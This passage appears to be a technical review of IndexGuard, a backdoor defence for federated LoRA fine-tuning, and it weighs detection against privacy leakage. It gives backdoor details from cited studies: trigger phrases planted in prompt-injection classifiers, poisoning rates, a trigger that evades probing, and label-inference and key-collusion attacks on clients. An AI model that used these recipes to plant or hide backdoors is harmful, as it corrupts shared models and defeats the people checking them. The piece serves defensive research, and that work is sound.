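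Under IndexGuard, every client receives the whole adapter in every round, so an attacker can learn more about what honest clients are changing than it could under Lockdown. It is unknown whether a backdoor would still work if the attacker's true index set had to resemble an honest client's.

The false-report test may already give part of the answer. If b changed the attackers' updates as well as their reports, the attackers' real changes at b = 0.1 looked almost harmless. Attack success was still 55.1%, and detection was close to guessing. A direct test would have attackers report truthfully and adapt their training to the detector, then measure attack success with the detector switched on.

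## What index sets reveal about triggers and about clients' data

Unusually high overlap within a cluster shows that its members changed similar parts of the adapter. The server can't determine from the overlap alone whether they planted a backdoor or, if they did, which trigger activates it and which answer it is meant to produce.

Index sets don't record whether each change was positive or negative, so if two groups of attackers used the same rare word to get opposite answers, their index sets could form a single cohesive cluster.

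A position identifies a layer, a matrix and a cell within it. But the same cell helps process all kinds of text, so a list of cells doesn't reveal a trigger's word or sentence structure, or the target answer.

### An honest minority that looks like attackers

Suppose 30 hospitals train a model to sort clinical notes by urgency. Of these, 24 write their notes in Spanish and six in Basque, and all are honest. Two Spanish-language hospitals overlap by 0.30 on average. Each Basque-language hospital fills 20% of its list with coordinates that all six change to handle Basque and that the others never report. The other 80% of its list overlaps with any hospital's list as usual. The average overlaps are then:

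- two Basque-language hospitals: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44
- one Basque-language and one Spanish-language hospital: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

If the six were instead attackers who write in Spanish and share a trigger that takes up 20% of their lists, the calculation and the overlap matrix would be the same.

The server treats both groups alike. The median cohesion is 0.37, which sets the threshold at 0.42, and the smaller cluster exceeds it at 0.44. Its six clients are also well below the size limit of 16.8, which protects only large minorities. The server therefore removes the six Basque-language hospitals, probably in every round, and the model never learns from notes in Basque. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exclude benign clients when clients' data differ greatly.

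Records from earlier rounds wouldn't help, because either group's members would cluster together in every round. The operator could ask the hospitals which language or specialty they work in, but attackers could invent an innocent explanation. Testing what the group's changes do to the model would provide stronger evidence.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but the server could run it on the six suspects alone and add their combined update to a test copy of the model. Dogani and colleagues don't propose this. The tester would insert possible cues into notes whose correct answer is known. If the hospitals are honest, the model should still label an urgent note in Basque as urgent. If they planted a backdoor, the trigger should produce the attackers' answer whatever else the note contains.

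Such a test gives up some privacy because a sum over six clients hides less than a sum over thirty, though the smaller sum may still hide a good deal. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), clients trained only the last layer of an image classifier, and one client's update revealed almost completely which labels it held. After averaging over five clients, attempts to recover label counts were no better than guessing. That result covers a single training step and a server that doesn't tamper with the model. A dishonest server could also request two sums that differ by one client and subtract them to isolate that client's update, so clients would have to refuse such requests.

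### What running the model adds

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how much a tester can learn this way. The experiments used finished adapters, not federated updates. Most used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, fine-tuned to recognise prompt injections, texts with hidden instructions meant to hijack another model.

Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example was an injection that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labeled "benign". With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning.

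Lelle then put other phrases in front of the injections. The table gives the share of these injections that an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples classified as benign.

| Phrase in front of the injection | Called benign |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% |
| Another RFC with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
| Another technical standard with a section number | 17% |
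| A section number alone | 5% |

The model had mostly learned to react to "RFC", not to technical citations in general. When Lelle planted the same trigger in Llama 3.2 1B, it reacted to "per" instead. Phrases beginning with "per" activated the backdoor 90% of the time, and other phrases did so 5% of the time. The cue a model learns can therefore be broader than the attacker's phrase and can differ between models.

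This breadth helps the tester. Lelle's detector tries about 20 phrases and calculates the average success rate and the gap between the best phrase's rate and that average. It perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, even when the phrases did not include the exact trigger, as long as some of them mentioned an RFC.

Without an RFC phrase, the detector missed four or five of the 30, depending on the number used. All the missed adapters had only 15 to 19 poisoned examples and therefore fairly weak backdoors. A federated server could face similar cases, because one round's update may contain only a faint backdoor. Lelle set the thresholds on the same four clean adapters, so the lack of false alarms among them doesn't show how the detector would perform on others.

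A different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", was harder to find because the model did not react the same way to any other category of phrase that Lelle tried. The gap between the best phrase and the average therefore gave no warning at all. A tester who doesn't think of the right words can run the model many times without finding the trigger.

These tests were also easier than others may be, because there were only two labels and the tester could count the injections that the model classified as benign. A model that writes free text can misbehave in many ways, so the tester would have to recognise the bad reply as well as find the trigger.

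Reading the adapter's values was not a reliable substitute. One statistic, the spread in the size of the changes across the adapter's parts, separated the same 34 adapters perfectly, but its AUC was 0.65 on the 7B version of Qwen because the random starting values affected it more than the poisoning did.

Lelle also looked for the part of the model that carried the backdoor. These adapters covered the attention matrices and the MLP layers, which process each word's representation after attention has combined information from different words. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered inputs but replaced the output of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with a clean adapter's output. Doing this for one MLP matrix reduced attack success from 73.3% to as little as 3.3%, while doing it for the attention value matrix never reduced attack success below 46.7%.

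IndexGuard monitors the query and value matrices. In its experiments, only these matrices have adapters, so the backdoor must be in them. If an operator also trained adapters in the MLP layers without monitoring them, much of the backdoor might never appear in an index set. The evidence for this is thin, because Lelle compared one poisoned adapter with one clean one and did not test the query matrix in this way.

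### How OLIVE inferred clients' labels from positions

Index sets may reveal more about honest clients' data than about triggers. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022) demonstrated this in *OLIVE* for federated learning without adapters.

Their server has a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory whose contents even the server's operator can't read. To save bandwidth, each client sends only its k largest changes, as encrypted pairs of position and value. A program inside the protected area decrypts them and adds them up. The operator can still see which memory addresses the program accesses, and to add a change at position 8, the program has to access the eighth cell of the running total. The operator therefore learns every client's positions, the same information that IndexGuard's clients send when they don't hash their lists.

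The attack aims to find out which labels a client holds. In a medical federation, a label could be a diagnosis. The operator needs the current global model and some labelled test data, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each label, it calculates the model's gradient on test examples with that label.
2. It records the k positions with the largest gradients as the label's reference set.
3. It compares the client's positions with every reference set and gives each label a score.
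4. If it knows how many labels the client holds, it picks that many with the highest scores. Otherwise it splits the scores into a high group and a low group and picks the high one.

The score can be the Jaccard similarity or the output of a small neural network trained to predict labels from positions. Suppose client 4 from the toy example trains on news items and reports positions 3, 12, 30 and 36. The reference sets here are invented.

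| Topic | Reference set | Shared positions | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5, 12, 17, 40 | 12 | 0.14 |
| Sports | 3, 12, 22, 30 | 3, 12, 30 | 0.60 |
| Business | 3, 9, 30, 36 | 3, 30, 36 | 0.60 |
| Science and technology | 1, 14, 22, 33 | none | 0 |

The operator would conclude that the client mostly holds sports and business news.

Kato and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets. MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 have ten labels each, while CIFAR-100 (photographs) and Purchase100 (shopping records) have 100 each. The models were small, with about 45,000 to 200,000 parameters. By default, the server sampled 100 of 1,000 clients in each of three rounds, and each sampled client sent the largest 10% of its changes. Under these settings, about 90% of the clients that take part do so only once, so the operator usually has only one index set per client.

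The attack had a high success rate when clients held few labels. Finding the exact set of labels became harder with each additional label, but the label with the highest score usually belonged to the client. The simple Jaccard score did about as well as the neural networks on every dataset except MNIST.

The attack succeeded more often when clients sent fewer positions. When CIFAR-100 clients held two labels each and sent 10% of their changes, the success rate was low. At 1.25% it was about 90% or higher, and at 0.3% it was almost 100%. A random guess would find the right pair of labels once in 4,950 tries. Kato and colleagues explain that the positions linked to particular labels stand out more in a shorter list.

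A smaller K would shorten the messages and reduce overlap by chance, but it might reveal more about each client's data. IndexGuard's timings suggest a K of 10% of the coordinates, a setting at which the attack on CIFAR-100 was weak. Even 10% may not be safe, because the attack worked well at that setting on the datasets with ten labels, and AG News has only four. However, clients in IndexGuard's experiments often hold several topics in unequal amounts, and Kato and colleagues did not try to infer proportions.

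Two further tests suggest that weak countermeasures would fail. On MNIST, the attack worked almost as well when the operator had only ten test examples per label. On CIFAR-10, it also worked when the operator could see only which 64-byte blocks of memory the program accessed. Each block holds up to 16 parameters, so revealing small groups of neighbouring positions instead of exact ones might not protect clients much.

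Their defence is an oblivious algorithm, one whose memory accesses don't depend on the data. The program appends a zero entry for every position to the list of clients' changes, then sorts the list by position, comparing entries in a fixed order. It goes through the list once to add up entries with the same position, then sorts again to separate the totals from the leftover entries. For a model with a million parameters, this takes a few seconds, more than ten times faster than a general-purpose method, and it doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

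IndexGuard can't adopt this defence directly because its server needs the overlaps. Kato and colleagues also note that randomly chosen positions carry no such risk, but those positions would be useless for detecting attackers. Index sets both help to detect backdoors and leak private information because they depend on what a client trained on.

The server could also use the attack for defence. It could train a copy of the adapter on a suspected trigger, record which positions change most, and compare them with the lists from a suspicious cluster. Like Lelle's detector, this method could only find triggers that the server's operator thinks of.

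### Leakage from adapters and from positions alone

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published attack that infers private data from adapter index sets alone, but research on two related questions suggests that such an attack is possible.

The first is whether adapters leak at all. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) reconstructed private images from the LoRA gradients of vision models, even though adapters have far fewer parameters than the full model. They conclude that LoRA does not by itself prevent leakage. Their attacker reads the values of each client's update, which secure aggregation would hide.

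The other question is how much positions reveal without values. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that clients who send only their largest changes need to protect the positions as well. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) measured the leakage in a different setting, where a device runs the first layers of an image model and a server runs the remaining layers. To save bandwidth, the device sends the server only the largest 5% of the numbers it computes.

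Hoefler and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the original image from different parts of this message. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. These are the results for TinyImageNet.

| What the attacker receives | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| All numbers, without any omitted | 0.559 |
| Largest 5%, positions and values | 0.435 |
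| Positions only | 0.428 |
| Values at random positions | 0.145 |
| Random positions only | 0.142 |

Almost everything the attacker could recover from the shortened message came from the positions. For photographs of faces, the positions alone were enough to identify people far more often than chance. An attacker without example images did much worse, reaching a similarity of only 0.059 from positions, so testing with a weak attacker could make positions look harmless.

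An adapter's index set would probably reveal less about any single example than a message in the image experiment does, because each of those messages describes one picture, whereas an index set summarises changes from a client's whole dataset. A server is more likely to learn which topics a client's data covers than to reconstruct a particular document. Operators could measure this leakage directly by running the same kind of test on adapters, with positions and values separated.

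Index sets can also carry a lot of information. Hoefler and colleagues use the share of positions in a set to calculate the most information the set can convey. When a set includes 10% of positions, the limit is 0.47 bits per coordinate, or about 1.08 million bits (134 kilobytes) per client and round for the Llama-3.2-3B adapter. The private part is surely much smaller, since much of an index set reflects the common task, but the set's size does not rule out a leak.

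### Hashing the positions

Dogani and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for an analysis of leakage through indices, but that appendix contains only a heading. Another appendix describes the protection: clients send salted hashes of their indices. They calculate each round's salt from a secret key that all clients hold.

The protection depends on the server not knowing the key. Dogani and colleagues suggest that the federation's coordinator could give the key to the clients, but if the coordinator also runs the server, the server would know it too. In that case, the clients would have to agree on a key among themselves.

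Even then, one client that shares the key with the server exposes all the others. The Llama adapter has only 2,293,760 positions, so the server can hash them all with the round's salt in seconds on an ordinary computer, then look up each client's hashes in the result. If position 8 hashes to "f3a", every client that sent "f3a" reported position 8. The same key produces the salts for all rounds, so the server can also decode any earlier lists it stored.

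A deliberately slow hash function would not solve this. When K = M/10, an honest client hashes a tenth of all positions every round. The server can hash all of them with only ten times as much computation, and it can decode every client's list with a single search.

Dogani and colleagues acknowledge the danger of collusion and leave it to future work. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to handle dishonest clients, because an attacker willing to poison the model may also be willing to leak a key.

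Hashing also leaves visible the overlap matrix, which shows which clients resemble each other. In the published matrix, six of the 21 honest clients (numbers 10, 11, 17, 20, 29 and 30) overlap with one another by at least 0.30. Four others (12, 19, 23 and 25) overlap with one another by at least 0.27, but no pair across the two groups overlaps by more than 0.27. The first group may well hold news on similar topics, though the paper doesn't list each client's topics. These groups were also easy to pick out only after seeing the numbers. If the server knew what one client in the first group had data about, it could guess the same for the other five without decoding any hashes.

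A trusted execution environment could also hide the matrix if the server compared the index sets inside it and released only the list of excluded clients. This would require an oblivious algorithm for comparing positions, whereas Kato and colleagues designed theirs to add up updates.

### Private comparison and verified reports

Hashing doesn't stop clients from sending false positions, and it conflicts with the proofs that would catch false reports. In the formal scheme, each client uses a different salt, so the server can't count overlaps, while the prototype leaves the positions public.

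| Version | Can the server count overlaps? | Are positions hidden? | Are reports verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain positions | Yes | No | No |
| Hashes with a shared salt | Yes | Yes, unless a client leaks the key | No |
| Formal proof with separate salts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prototype proof | Yes | No | Yes, for an update of 32 numbers |

A combined version seems possible, in which each client proves that it hashed its true positions with the salt that all clients share. For the Llama adapter, the proof would have to cover the hashing of 229,376 positions in addition to the existing check, which is already far too slow at that size. One leaked key would still expose every client's list. Dogani and colleagues have shown private comparison and verified reporting only separately, and have not built or tested a version that combines them.
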